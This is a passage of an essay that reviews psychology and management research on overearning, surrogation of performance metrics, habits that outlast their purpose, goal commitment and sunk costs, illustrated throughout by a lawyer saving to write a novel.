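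When Shafir and his colleagues asked which woman was doing better in economic terms, about seven in ten people correctly said Ann. When they asked other people which woman was happier, nearly two thirds said Barbara. Most people can evidently account for inflation when asked about economic terms, but many don't otherwise. However, the happiness question was about someone else, so respondents who weren't fooled by inflation might still have chosen Barbara because they expected her to be fooled.

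### More chocolate than anyone wanted

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would let people work far less within a century. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) compares this prediction with American figures, which show that output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012 but the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. These figures alone don't prove that anyone works too much, since people may want larger houses, savings in case of illness or something to leave to their children, and some like their jobs.

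Hsee and three colleagues designed an experiment in *Overearning* (2013) that ruled out those reasons. Bownds (2013) quotes their description on his blog. Each person sat at a computer with headphones for two five-minute periods. In the first, she could relax and listen to music or press a key that interrupted the music with a noise. A set number of noises earned her one chocolate. In the second, she could eat her chocolates but not earn more, and she had to leave any she didn't eat. The researchers told everyone these rules in advance and said that the only objective was to be as happy as possible during the experiment.

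"High earners" got a chocolate for every 20 times they heard the noise, which resembled sawing, and "low earners" got one for every 120. Chicago Booth Review reports that the high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5, which according to HuffPost was fewer than they had predicted they could eat. The researchers also described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates would satisfy them. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that they said four, almost exactly what the high earners ate.

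Hsee and his colleagues call this *mindless accumulation*, meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. Their main evidence is that people did about the same amount of work at either rate of pay. The averages suggest that the better-paid people worked somewhat less, since it takes 300 noises to earn 2.5 chocolates at the low rate and about 215 to earn 10.7 at the high rate. Still, they could have earned the four chocolates they ate with about 80 noises. They might have wanted a spare chocolate or two in case they were hungrier than expected, but that hardly explains six. Some people may also have pressed the key because there was little else to do in the laboratory.

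In the second study, people could make themselves worse off by earning too much. They earned jokes instead of chocolates, and all their jokes then appeared on screen within three minutes, so the more they earned, the less time they had for each. The best number was 6.6 on average. People who went straight to work earned 11.3, which left them about 16 seconds per joke. The others, whom the researchers had first asked how many jokes they wanted, earned 6.9 and reported being significantly happier.

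This result is the best evidence that people were failing to think ahead. One question removed nearly all the excess, which would be hard to explain if people had come to value a high count for itself. Mill's miser, by contrast, could say how much money he needs and would still go on collecting. But the question also gave each person a number to aim at, so some may have stopped because they had reached it rather than because they were thinking about jokes.

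In the third study, people earned a chocolate for every ten noises they listened to. When they reached twelve chocolates, a message told some of them that they could earn no more, although they could keep listening to the noise. The rest could keep earning. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working* reports that people earned about 9 chocolates on average with the cap and 15 without it, while both groups ate about 7. The people with a cap listened to less noise and more music, and said they were happier.

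The cap is effectively a contingency degradation test, because the noise produced no more chocolates after the twelfth. People stopped at that point, so the work itself hadn't become an end. When they could continue, they pursued a larger pile of chocolates. The averages also suggest that the excess was very uneven. If half of each group reached twelve, for instance, those who were free to continue must have averaged about 24 to produce the difference between 9 and 15. A few people may have enjoyed watching the total rise, and the cap would have stopped them as well as people who kept earning without thinking. The third study therefore can't distinguish these groups, though the question about jokes gives some indication.

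Hsee and his colleagues speculate that people keep earning because for most of history they needed all they could gather to survive. The three studies don't test that idea. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that he wasn't claiming the results applied directly to real life, only that they might.

Other researchers have found overearning too. *When enough is not enough* (2020) reports two laboratory studies with real rewards, in which people who scored higher on a greed questionnaire overearned more. The second study tested 185 people, 133 of them twice. Those 133 overearned less the second time, so they seem to have learned from experience, but they still earned too much, and the greedier ones still earned more than the rest. The people who didn't come back may have differed from those who did.

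A separate survey of 297 people examined why greedy people do this. They found the pursuit of wealth more important, but didn't seem to find the work less unpleasant. That sounds more like Mill's miser than like absent-mindedness. This is a correlation in self-reports, and someone can think wealth important because of what it buys. But it does suggest that overearners include both people who never asked how much they wanted and people for whom a large pile of money has some appeal in itself. Asking how much they want should help the first group more.

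Gechert and Siebert (2019), in *Preferences over Wealth*, found a similar split with saving. In their experiment, 180 students decided when to spend their money. Savings earned no interest and waiting brought no other benefit, so the best plan was to spend everything immediately. Half the students did, but on average participants built up wealth and kept it. Gechert and Siebert treat this as possible evidence that people like holding wealth for its own sake. But students who have always heard that saving is prudent may also have followed that rule where it didn't apply. If so, a clearer explanation of the game might have changed their minds.

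### Measures at work

Michael Norton of Harvard Business School, discussing the overearning experiments in remarks that the Association for Psychological Science reproduced, pointed out that chocolates are easier to count than the pleasure of eating them. Accumulating money or candy is tempting partly because people can see how much they have, which is harder to do with happiness. Similarly, organisations want loyal customers or good service but can't observe either directly, so they choose a number to represent it.

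The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler use the word *surrogation* for a manager's tendency to lose sight of what a measure is supposed to represent and to act as though the measure were the thing itself. Suppose the lawyer's firm wants to serve its clients well and tracks the hours each lawyer bills them. A colleague finds a way to settle a common kind of dispute in half the time. A partner who has surrogated will see the new method as a decline in service, because the hours go down. Another partner may oppose it only because his bonus depends on hours. Like the staff in the earlier example who produced easy bugs to fix, he hasn't confused the measure with the service, because he knows the clients would be better off.

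The two partners are hard to tell apart from outside, but they should behave differently when the bonus ends. The second would drop his objection, while the first would still believe that more hours meant better service.

In their first experiments, reported in *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler tested whether pay makes surrogation worse. Participants played managers, and those whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal surrogated more than those whose pay depended on several measures of the same goal. A likely reason is that several measures will sometimes conflict. A law partner who sees billed hours rise while client satisfaction falls has to ask what the firm meant by good service, but one who sees only billed hours may never need to.

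Their second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), tested a different remedy. Participants who helped choose the strategy surrogated less than those who were given it. This makes sense if choosing a strategy forces people to think about its purpose before they see any figures, much as the question about jokes did. Michael Harris and Tayler (2019) turned both findings into advice for companies in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, adding that talking to employees about the strategy isn't enough.

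Their main example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured them by the number of products each customer held. Employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The case is ambiguous because anyone who secretly opens an account for a customer can hardly believe that he is deepening the relationship. Many of the staff were under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, which would explain what they did even if they understood the bank's purpose. The executives who read the rising figures as good news are more likely to have surrogated, if anyone did.

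Researchers have two main explanations of surrogation. One comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. Asked "Are our clients well served?", they might instead answer "How many hours did we bill?" The other explanation is that people adopt the measure because their pay depends on it, and perhaps later persuade themselves that it was a good measure. If incentives were the only cause, surrogation should disappear when nobody's pay depends on the measure.

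In *Surrogation Fundamentals* (2022), Paul Black and colleagues report that people surrogate even without incentive pay. Together with the 2012 results, this suggests that having a measure is enough to cause surrogation and that linking pay to a single measure makes it worse. Incentives may also work indirectly, because someone who has spent a year distorting their work to fit a number has a motive to believe that the number matters. In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (2019), Jeremiah Bentley let people explain their performance in words as well as report the figure. This reduced both the distortion and the surrogation, perhaps because a written explanation has to mention things that the number leaves out.

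All these remedies work by making people think about what the measure stands for. Their success suggests that the participants still wanted the real thing and had lost track of the difference between it and the measure. But the participants had used their measures only for the length of an experiment. A partner who has watched his billed hours for twenty years, and has received praise and money whenever they rose, has had far more opportunity to grow attached to the number itself. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen includes this change under the name "value capture". A useful study would follow partners at a firm that had stopped counting hours and see how many kept a private tally.

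## How a habit outlives its reason

In the experiments with lights and sugar, a signal kept its value after the reward it predicted had gone bad. An action can do the same. Suppose the lawyer goes to the office every Saturday because the firm pays extra for weekend work, and she wants the extra money only for her novel. Each week she could predict what a Saturday at the office will bring and decide based on how much she wants it, which psychologists call *goal-directed* choice. Or she could repeat what was rewarded on earlier Saturdays, which is a *habit*. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) uses driving to show why people need both. A learner driver has to plan each manoeuvre, but with practice she changes gear automatically and can attend to something else.

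A common model of habit gives each action a stored value for each situation. After every repetition, that value moves part of the way toward the latest reward, by the same rule that gave the light its value. Suppose the extra pay is worth 10 to her, a Saturday at home is worth 5, and the stored value moves a tenth of the way each time. After a few years, the stored value of going in is very close to 10. One Friday she gives up the novel, so the extra pay is now worth nothing to her. If she predicts and compares, she stays at home because 0 is less than 5, but if she relies on the stored value, she goes in because it is still about 10. The stored value changes only after she works a Saturday and gets nothing she wanted from it, and then it falls only to 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9. It takes seven such Saturdays to drop below 5.

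Habits wear off in this model, so it could explain a few pointless months at the firm but not ten pointless years. Other theories don't include a stored value. Instead, each reward strengthens a direct link between a situation and a response, and the outcome of the response has no other role. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes the usual view of how such a link takes over. A rat at first presses a lever because it expects food, but with practice the link between the lever and pressing strengthens until it influences the rat more than the expectation does.

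### From rats to people

The evidence for this began with outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another for nothing. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food, so illness alone could not explain the drop. The rats evidently pressed because they wanted what the lever produced. A year later, Adams reported that rats with much more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

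The way food is delivered also matters. On a *ratio schedule*, the amount of food depends on how many times the rat presses the lever. On an *interval schedule*, food becomes available only after some time has passed, and pressing faster before then earns nothing. Rats on interval schedules are less sensitive to devaluation, perhaps because they get little evidence that pressing more brings more food. A monthly salary is more like an interval schedule, and a fee for each contract more like a ratio schedule. By this comparison, a salaried lawyer would be more likely to work from habit than a freelance one, though this extrapolates a long way from rats.

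People can act like Adams and Dickinson's rats. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which people worked for two foods, ate one of them until they wanted no more, and then worked less for that one. It was harder to show that practice makes people insensitive to such a change, but Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this in 2009. Their 31 participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. People with one day's practice pressed less for that snack afterward, but people with three days' practice kept pressing.

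For years this was the only published demonstration of its kind in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five attempts to reproduce the effect, including two close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

| Task | People | Practice compared | What made the outcome worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one wrist |
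| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins began to cost points |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |

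In all five experiments, people responded less once the outcome was worthless, and extra practice did not reliably change the size of that drop. Once one wrist was safe from shocks, for example, people mostly stopped pressing the pedal that had protected it but kept pressing the other. Only the noise experiment came close to showing an effect of practice, and there the people with the most practice adjusted as well as those with the least. Many participants kept pressing for a snack they had just had enough of, but this was no more common after three days of practice than after one.

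de Wit and colleagues also found an oddity in the original experiment. Tricomi's participants learned on their first day that they needn't press if they didn't want any more of the snacks. The one-day group took the test a short time later, but the three-day group took it two days later. So the three-day group may have kept pressing because the instruction was no longer fresh in their minds. The new experiments repeated the instruction every day. De Wit and her colleagues suspected that this detail was minor, but it shows how easily something other than habit could produce the result.

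Five failures to produce habits in the laboratory don't show that people have no habits. Three days may be too short, since a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254. The participants may also have formed habits but been able to override them because they had nothing else to think about.

### Habits under time pressure

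To test the idea that people override their habits, Hardwick (2019) gave them too little time to do it. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters, and practised this for 4,000 trials over four days. Hardwick then swapped the correct keys for two of the letters. When people could take their time, the practice didn't hold them back. They needed about 44 trials to learn the new arrangement, compared with about 40 when they had hardly practised the old one.

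Next they had to press a key in time with the last of four tones. The letter appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, giving them between 0 and 1.2 seconds to prepare. With less than about 0.3 seconds, they were guessing. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with longer, they mostly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, they did not revert to the old key in this way.

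Hardwick's explanation is that a person who sees the letter automatically prepares the practised response, then a little later works out the correct one and replaces it. If she has to act between those two moments, she gives the practised response. A habit can therefore exist for years without showing in her behaviour, as long as she always has half a second to spare. However, after four days of practice, people still occasionally pressed the old key by mistake even with about a second to prepare.

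The result is good evidence that practice creates habits in people, but the lawyer's problem is different. Hardwick's participants still wanted to get the answer right, and only the means of doing so had changed. The lawyer also has much longer than half a second to decide whether to resign.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Pool and colleagues tried to reproduce Tricomi's result at several sites, and Gera and colleagues tried with participants in a scanner, in case its noise and stress had contributed to the original result. Neither team found that extra practice made people less sensitive to the loss of value. However, when they sorted participants by behavior, most people seemed to have barely adjusted to the loss, whether they had practiced more or less. Both teams concluded that one day of practice on the task is enough to form a habit, so further practice has no added effect.

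In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a more ordinary explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned, and they could take it home for later. In another experiment, smokers who had smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would soon want another. Both groups still had a reason for what they did, so these aren't cases of a habit outliving its reason.

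To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds, each worth money. After the training, they told the students that gold would now cost them money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 adjusted to some extent. If anything, practice seemed to help, since 40 of the 52 students who had trained for three days clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 who had trained for one.

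The students who adjusted least also tended to rate gold as less unpleasant after the announcement, as though they had missed or misunderstood it. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments. But the correlations are weak, between 0.2 and about 0.3. Unless the ratings are a poor measure of what people wanted, much of the variation must have some other cause. Announcing a change in value may also make people stop and think in a way that eating too many snacks doesn't, and the experiment had no comparison group that ate snacks.

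Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) combined devaluation with time pressure in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* Participants played a character, Sam, who earned happiness points by phoning or cycling to various organisations. Each participant completed 1,440 training trials over six days. For 29 of them, Sam then grew bored with one of the outcomes, such as meeting people, so they had to stop responding to the organisations that led to it. For another 28, two organisations changed how they wanted Sam to contact them. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. Time pressure brought out old responses when participants had to switch to a new one, but not when they had to stop pursuing an outcome they no longer valued.

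These tests differ in both what has changed and what they require, and holding back a response may be easier than replacing it. Rafei and colleagues point to research by Du and Haith, who found an effect of long practice on holding back, but only with associations that people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Six days of practice may be too few. But even hurried people don't always follow a habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports a task with a 0.6-second limit, in which at least half the participants seemed to adjust the habit's influence according to whether it helped or hindered them.

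The stored-value model itself also has a problem. If habits come from stored values, people who rely heavily on those values in other learning tasks should do worse at devaluation tests. de Wit and colleagues describe two studies that tested this, one of them by Gillan and colleagues. People who planned ahead more in a separate task adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but how much people relied on stored values made no difference. This suggests that people who keep pursuing something worthless may be failing to plan, rather than acting on an especially strong habit.

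### Stale popcorn

In the best-known demonstration of a habit outliving its reason, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave filmgoers at a cinema popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate less when it was stale, but people with a strong popcorn habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like the stale popcorn. De Wit and colleagues note that in a meeting room, the strength of a person's cinema habit no longer predicted how much stale popcorn they ate.

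Neal and his colleagues also broke the habit inside the cinema by asking people to eat with their non-dominant hand. Even those with strong habits then ate less of the stale popcorn, although the film, the seat and the popcorn were all the same. Using the other hand would be only a minor nuisance to someone who really wanted the popcorn. The awkward movement seems to have made people notice what they were eating.

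The filmgoers were in no hurry, so time pressure can't be essential. But they were watching a film, and de Wit and colleagues think that laboratory experiments may need a similar distraction for habits to show. The researchers couldn't assign people a popcorn habit, so those with strong habits may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The changes of room and hand make this less worrying, since a general indifference to stale food should have persisted through both.

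If a lawyer goes in on Saturdays mainly from habit, an office move might have the same effect as the change of hand by disrupting the cues she responds to, such as the train she takes and the desk she sits at.

### Choosing a goal by habit

None of this closely resembles the case of Goertzel's acquaintances, who kept their jobs for years and presumably planned their careers with some care. A habit that works by triggering movements can't account for that kind of planning. But people might choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it.

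Kool (2018) gives an everyday example of how habit and planning can cooperate. A woman habitually checks the traffic before she leaves work. Habit gives her the goal of checking, but she may still have to search for a radio station that carries the traffic report. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris (2015) argued that people often choose goals by habit. Predicting the consequences of every possible goal is far harder than planning how to reach one, so a stored value is most useful for choosing the goal.

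Cushman and Morris tested this with a game in which different actions usually led to the same intermediate goal. Occasionally, chance sent a player somewhere else, where she might win a reward unrelated to the goal she had been pursuing. A good planner would ignore such a win, while a player with a simple habit would repeat the action she had just taken. They found that players also became more likely to pursue the same goal again through a different action. The win had apparently raised the stored value of the goal, and the players then worked out how to reach it.

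The lawyer could do the same on a larger scale. Each January she sets out to bill more hours than the year before, because that has always worked out well. She then plans intelligently, taking on the right clients and delegating dull work to juniors. If a client leaves, she changes the plan at once, so nobody watching would say she acts from habit. Yet she may never have asked whether she still wants what the hours were for. Better planning then makes matters worse, because she becomes more successful at something she has no reason to do.

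*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) adds a way for such a goal to sustain itself. What counts as a reward depends partly on what a person is trying to do. A record number of hours pleases the lawyer because she was aiming for one, and her pleasure raises the stored value of aiming for one again. In the earlier example, the stored value of a Saturday at the office fell towards zero once she stopped wanting the money. But if reaching her target still feels worth 6 to her, the stored value falls only to 6. That is more than the 5 she gets from a day at home, so she never stops going to the office on Saturdays. The example doesn't establish whether people's minds attach rewards to subgoals in this way.

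There is some indirect evidence. Molinaro and Collins report that people often reuse goals they have pursued before and return to tasks at which they have succeeded. But a sensible planner would often do that too, since past success is a good guide to what she can do. Cushman and Morris's game is better evidence because the reward was irrelevant. However, its players spent only an hour or so choosing among goals they cared little about, and nobody has shown that people choose careers this way.

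### Food restriction in anorexia nervosa

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which people persistently restrict what they eat despite serious harm to their health. The psychiatrist Timothy Walsh argued in 2013 that habit helps explain why the disorder is so hard to change. In his account, restriction starts as a means to an end, such as losing weight, and at first it brings rewards, which may include other people's approval. With long repetition it becomes automatic and can continue after the rewards have gone. If he is right, a patient may keep restricting despite sincerely wanting to recover.

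The main evidence from the brain is a 2015 study by Karin Foerde, Walsh and colleagues. Patients' food choices were more closely linked than other people's to activity in the dorsal striatum, an area that researchers associate with habits in animals. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the area is also involved in other kinds of learning and choice.

The behavioural evidence is less favourable to Walsh's account. de Wit and colleagues report that patients with anorexia did not fail outcome devaluation tests, although people with several other conditions did. A general tendency to form habits therefore seems unlikely to be the cause. But someone with an ordinary tendency to form habits can still have a strong habit concerning food, so this result doesn't rule out the account.

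Critics can also object that restriction often takes deliberate effort and that some patients defend it as something they value, which sounds more like a goal than an automatic response. Habitual goal selection might reconcile the two views, since a patient could adopt the goal automatically and pursue it deliberately. But this would be hard to distinguish from simply holding the goal, and the distinction matters for treatment because changing a patient's routines might help with an automatic response but do little about something the patient believes in.

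### Automatic plans that still depend on a goal

Automatic behaviour can still serve its purpose. In psychology, an *implementation intention* is a plan that links a specific situation to a specific response, such as "When I've cleared away supper, I'll open the manuscript." Once the lawyer has made such a plan, the empty table can prompt her to start writing with little further thought, much as a habit would.

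Paschal Sheeran, Thomas Webb and Peter Gollwitzer (2005) tested whether these plans still depend on the goal behind them. In one study, planning when and where to work helped students more if they strongly intended to study. In another, a plan for a task affected performance only when the relevant goal was active in people's minds. So if the lawyer gave up the novel, clearing the table should no longer prompt her to work on the manuscript. Wood and colleagues likewise distinguish habits from automatic behaviour that needs an active goal.

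But the protection may not last, because carrying out the plan in the same place at the same time every evening is the kind of repetition that forms habits. If she takes the average 66 days to form one, by the end of the third month she may be opening the manuscript after supper whether or not she still wants to write it.

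## How commitment protects a goal from second thoughts

A habit takes weeks to form, but people can start to resist revising a decision as soon as they have made it. Psychologists distinguish between deliberating, when a person is still comparing goals, and implementing, when she has settled on one and is planning how to reach it. In three experiments by Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), people in one of these two frames of mind did a computer task while unrelated words appeared at random. Those who were deliberating later recognised the words better. If careers work the same way, the lawyer was more likely to notice an advertisement for a writers' grant while she was choosing a job than in the week after she signed her contract.

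*Goal shielding* is a more specific effect, in which thinking about one goal makes competing goals harder to bring to mind. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002), in *Forgetting all else*, found it consistently across six studies. The effect varied with how committed people were to the goal and with how tenacious, anxious or depressed they were. Researchers can detect shielding by timing how quickly people recognise words. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, describe an experiment in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to identify a word for a rival attraction, such as "basketball".

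Shah and colleagues also found that people suppress an alternative more strongly when it serves the same overall purpose as the goal they are pursuing, and less strongly when it would help them reach that goal. The lawyer's commitment to the firm should therefore make it hardest for her to think of options like teaching part-time or moving somewhere cheaper, because these would also pay for the novel. Taking up tennis should come to mind more easily, although it would do nothing for the book. But the effect in these experiments is on how readily a goal comes to mind, and nobody has shown that it can keep someone from thinking of an option for ten years.

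### A net half full of crabs

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people stay with a goal after a better one appears. Thirty people played a fishing game that paid 25 pence for each net they filled. On each turn, the screen offered them some quantity of crab, octopus or fish. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched from crab to fish lost all the crab. The offers changed gradually from turn to turn, and occasionally one rose or fell sharply.

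If the offers stayed the same, a player could work out the best choice by comparing how long each option would take:

turns needed = (size of the net − what it already holds) ÷ amount on offer each turn.

Suppose the net holds 40 and contains 10 crabs, and the game now offers 3 crabs or 10 fish a turn. The player needs ten more turns to finish with crabs but only four if she starts again with fish, so she should switch. If she already has 31 crabs, she needs only three more turns and should carry on. Being close to the end is a good reason to persist. The experimenters wanted to know whether people persist more than this justifies, so they compared each player with a computer model that simulated how the offers might change and chose whatever would fill the net soonest.

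The model predicted people's choices better than any simpler rule did, so the players were evidently looking ahead. But all of them held on to their current catch for longer than the model predicted, and this extra reluctance to switch grew as the net filled. In this report's terms, filling the current net with crab was a subgoal of filling as many nets as possible, and players sometimes pursued it at the expense of that parent goal. This happened within minutes, though they had no reason to care about the seafood beforehand.

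Switching could become worthwhile because the crab ran out, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or because the fish became plentiful, which they call temptation. Both influenced people less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation faded more. A lawyer who resembled these players would still notice if her firm cut her pay, but she might hardly notice a better way to finance the novel.

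Holton and colleagues propose that attention explains this persistence. In a second session, pictures of the three creatures flashed on the screen for half a second before each turn, and players then had to click where each had been. Their answers had no effect on the fishing. They were quicker and more accurate with the creature they were currently collecting, and their accuracy increased the longer they had been collecting it. People with a stronger bias also tended to persist too long, with a correlation of 0.5. But players' memory for the other two creatures did not get worse as they went on. The results are therefore better evidence that people pay more attention to their current goal than that they suppress its rivals. The bias in attention might also be a result of persistence rather than its cause.

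In the healthy players, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked how full the net was, even between decisions. As a further test, the researchers gave the game to 23 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. The four with damage in that area overpersisted less than the other patients and less than healthy people of the same age. A largely overlapping group of five filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people. The result is striking because brain damage rarely improves decisions, but it depends on very few patients. Holton and colleagues add that ignoring alternatives is probably more useful in ordinary life than in their game.

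### What people have spent and what they have left

Economists would call part of this a *sunk-cost effect*, in which people persist because of money, time or effort they have already spent and can't get back. A common explanation is that people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so they keep going with a failing project to avoid writing off what they put in. Being close to finishing is a separate influence. Suppose two lawyers have each spent ten years at a firm to finance a novel, and one needs to save for another year and the other for another ten. Their sunk costs are the same, so if the first is more reluctant to leave, it is because she is nearly done.

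The fishing game can't cleanly separate sunk costs from closeness to the end, since a fuller net means both more turns spent and fewer left. *Struggling to Let Go* (Hubley, 2024) gives better evidence on sunk costs alone. In one of its five studies, Hubley gave people a laboratory task they could not complete and varied how much they thought they had already invested in it. Those who thought they had invested more were less willing to give up. Real closeness to the end can't explain this, because no one could finish the task, although some people may have felt close. In another study, on people's own goals, those who thought they had invested more responded less to signs that the goal was out of reach. In a third, which followed people for a month, earlier investment predicted stronger commitment later.

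Neither effect easily explains why the lawyer stays after she meets her savings target. Closeness to completion should stop motivating her once she reaches the target, as it did for the players once the net was full, unless she keeps setting new targets, which people do. Sunk costs could keep her there longer if she sees her ten years of work as an investment in becoming a partner. But if she sees them as an investment in the novel, she would have to resign and write to avoid wasting them. The sunk-cost effect therefore seems to depend on which goal she thinks the effort was for, and it could strengthen a subgoal only after she has begun to treat it as a project of its own.

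People can also become attached to a goal before they have invested anything in it. Holton and colleagues describe a study in which adults and children chose between two goals. Some learned what each goal would require of them before they chose, and others learned it afterwards. Those who had already chosen mostly kept their choice after learning this. They had not yet spent any effort on the goal, so sunk costs can't explain why they stayed with it. Philosophers who write about intentions have a similar idea, that it takes more evidence to reopen a decision than it would have taken to decide the other way in the first place.

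Success at a subgoal can also get in the way of its parent goal without the person being attached to the subgoal. In a 2005 experiment, Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar asked dieters to mark how far they were from their ideal weight. Some used a scale that ended at 5 pounds and others used one that ended at 25, which made the same distance look like much better progress. Afterwards they could take an apple or a chocolate bar. Of the dieters who used the 25-pound scale, 85 per cent chose the chocolate, compared with 58 per cent of those who used the 5-pound scale. In 2006, Fishbach, Dhar and Ying Zhang argued that the effect of success depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as progress tend to ease off, while those who see it as a sign of how much the larger goal matters to them tend to do more.

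The lawyer might pay her bonus into the savings account, feel that she has done something for the novel, and watch television instead of writing. The deposit has eased her sense that she ought to work on the book, but she hasn't come to value saving for itself. If she did this every week, she would make as little progress on the novel as if the job had become her real goal, but a glance at the blank manuscript might be enough to get her writing.

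### When the reason goes away

Salespeople have long made use of people's tendency to stick with a decision after the reasons for it are gone. Burger and Caputo (2015) describe the *low-ball* technique, reportedly common in car showrooms. After a customer agrees to a price, the salesperson pretends to discover that the owner would lose money and says the car will cost $500 more. Customers are more likely to accept the higher price this way than if they had heard it at the start.

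Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the technique in 1978 by asking students to take part in an experiment that began at seven in the morning. The researchers told some students the time at once, and 31 per cent agreed. They asked the others to agree before telling them the time, and 56 per cent still agreed once they knew it. More than half of the second group turned up, compared with about a quarter of the first.

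The terms had got worse for these students, but they could still get whatever they had come for, just as the customer would still get the car. It is also unclear what the students were committed to. In 1981 Jerry Burger and Richard Petty found that the technique stopped working if a different person made the second request, which suggests that people had felt they owed something to whoever asked them first. Burger and Caputo think that three processes probably all contribute. If a sense of obligation explains much of the effect, low-balling is a poor model of a lawyer following a savings plan on her own.

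A study of household energy comes closer, because the researchers removed the reason itself. Pallak, Cook and Sullivan (1980), in *Commitment and Energy Conservation*, contacted 212 homeowners in Iowa. An interviewer explained how to save energy and asked two groups to commit to trying. The interviewer told one group that their names would be published with the results and promised the other anonymity. A third group made no commitment. The researchers later told the first group that their names would not be published, but the effect on their energy use persisted.

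They measured gas and electricity use. The abstract describes "lower rates of increased usage" among people who had expected publicity, so consumption evidently rose, but less for them. CBSM's *Using Commitment to Reduce Energy Consumption in Iowa City* reports a reduction of 10 to 20 per cent after one month, still visible through a year of meter readings, and no significant reduction in the other two groups. The two descriptions are compatible if the percentages compare the households that expected publicity with the rest.

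The households had cut back partly to look good in public, and they carried on when cutting back no longer had that result. They therefore appear to have failed a contingency degradation test, but saving energy also lowered their bills, both before and after the publicity was withdrawn. The promise may have got people started and the lower bills may have kept them going, in which case saving energy had become a means to a different goal. Money alone had not been enough to start the anonymous group, who had the same interview and could have saved just as much, but it might still be enough to stop someone from turning the heating back up. Meter readings can't show why people continued, so it would have helped to ask them.

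Attention is another possible explanation for lasting savings. In a separate, much smaller study by the same researchers, described in the National Academies' *Individuals and Households as Energy Users*, 17 Iowa homeowners noted their appliance use twice a day and read their meters weekly. After a month they were using 13 per cent less electricity than 16 comparison households, and the savings lasted for almost another year, although nobody had promised them publicity. People who expect to see their names in the newspaper presumably watch their meters too, so the lasting savings attributed to commitment may partly come from having learned where the electricity goes.

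In a later field experiment, *Public Commitment and Energy Conservation* (Shippee and Gregory, 1982), a mild public commitment saved more energy than a stronger one. The mild version simply associated volunteers with their community's conservation efforts. One possible reason for the result is that people who act under heavy pressure attribute their actions to the pressure, while those under light pressure have to find a reason of their own. That would fit the many accounts of commitment in which a decision lasts because people add reasons for it after making it. A lawyer who joined the firm for the money might tell her friends about the interesting cases, then come to believe what she has told them.

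### Are goals selfish?

The psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh go further, in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). They propose that a goal, once active, steers a person's thoughts and actions toward its own completion and nothing else, whether or not this is good for the person overall. The word "selfish" is a metaphor, as it is for genes. Huang and Bargh's model makes four predictions:

- Goals can guide behaviour without the person being aware of them.
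- The most active or motivating goal reorganises what she notices and does so as to favour its completion.
- Conscious and unconscious goals work in similar ways, because the conscious kind evolved from the unconscious kind.
- A person's behaviour over time will look inconsistent, since different goals direct it at different moments.

On this view, subgoal alienation needs no special explanation. A subgoal is a goal like any other, and while it is active, nothing connects it to the reason the person adopted it. The lawyer plans her novel on Sunday, then on Monday fights for a client who will take up every evening until spring. Her priorities depend on which goal is active, so she isn't confused about them.

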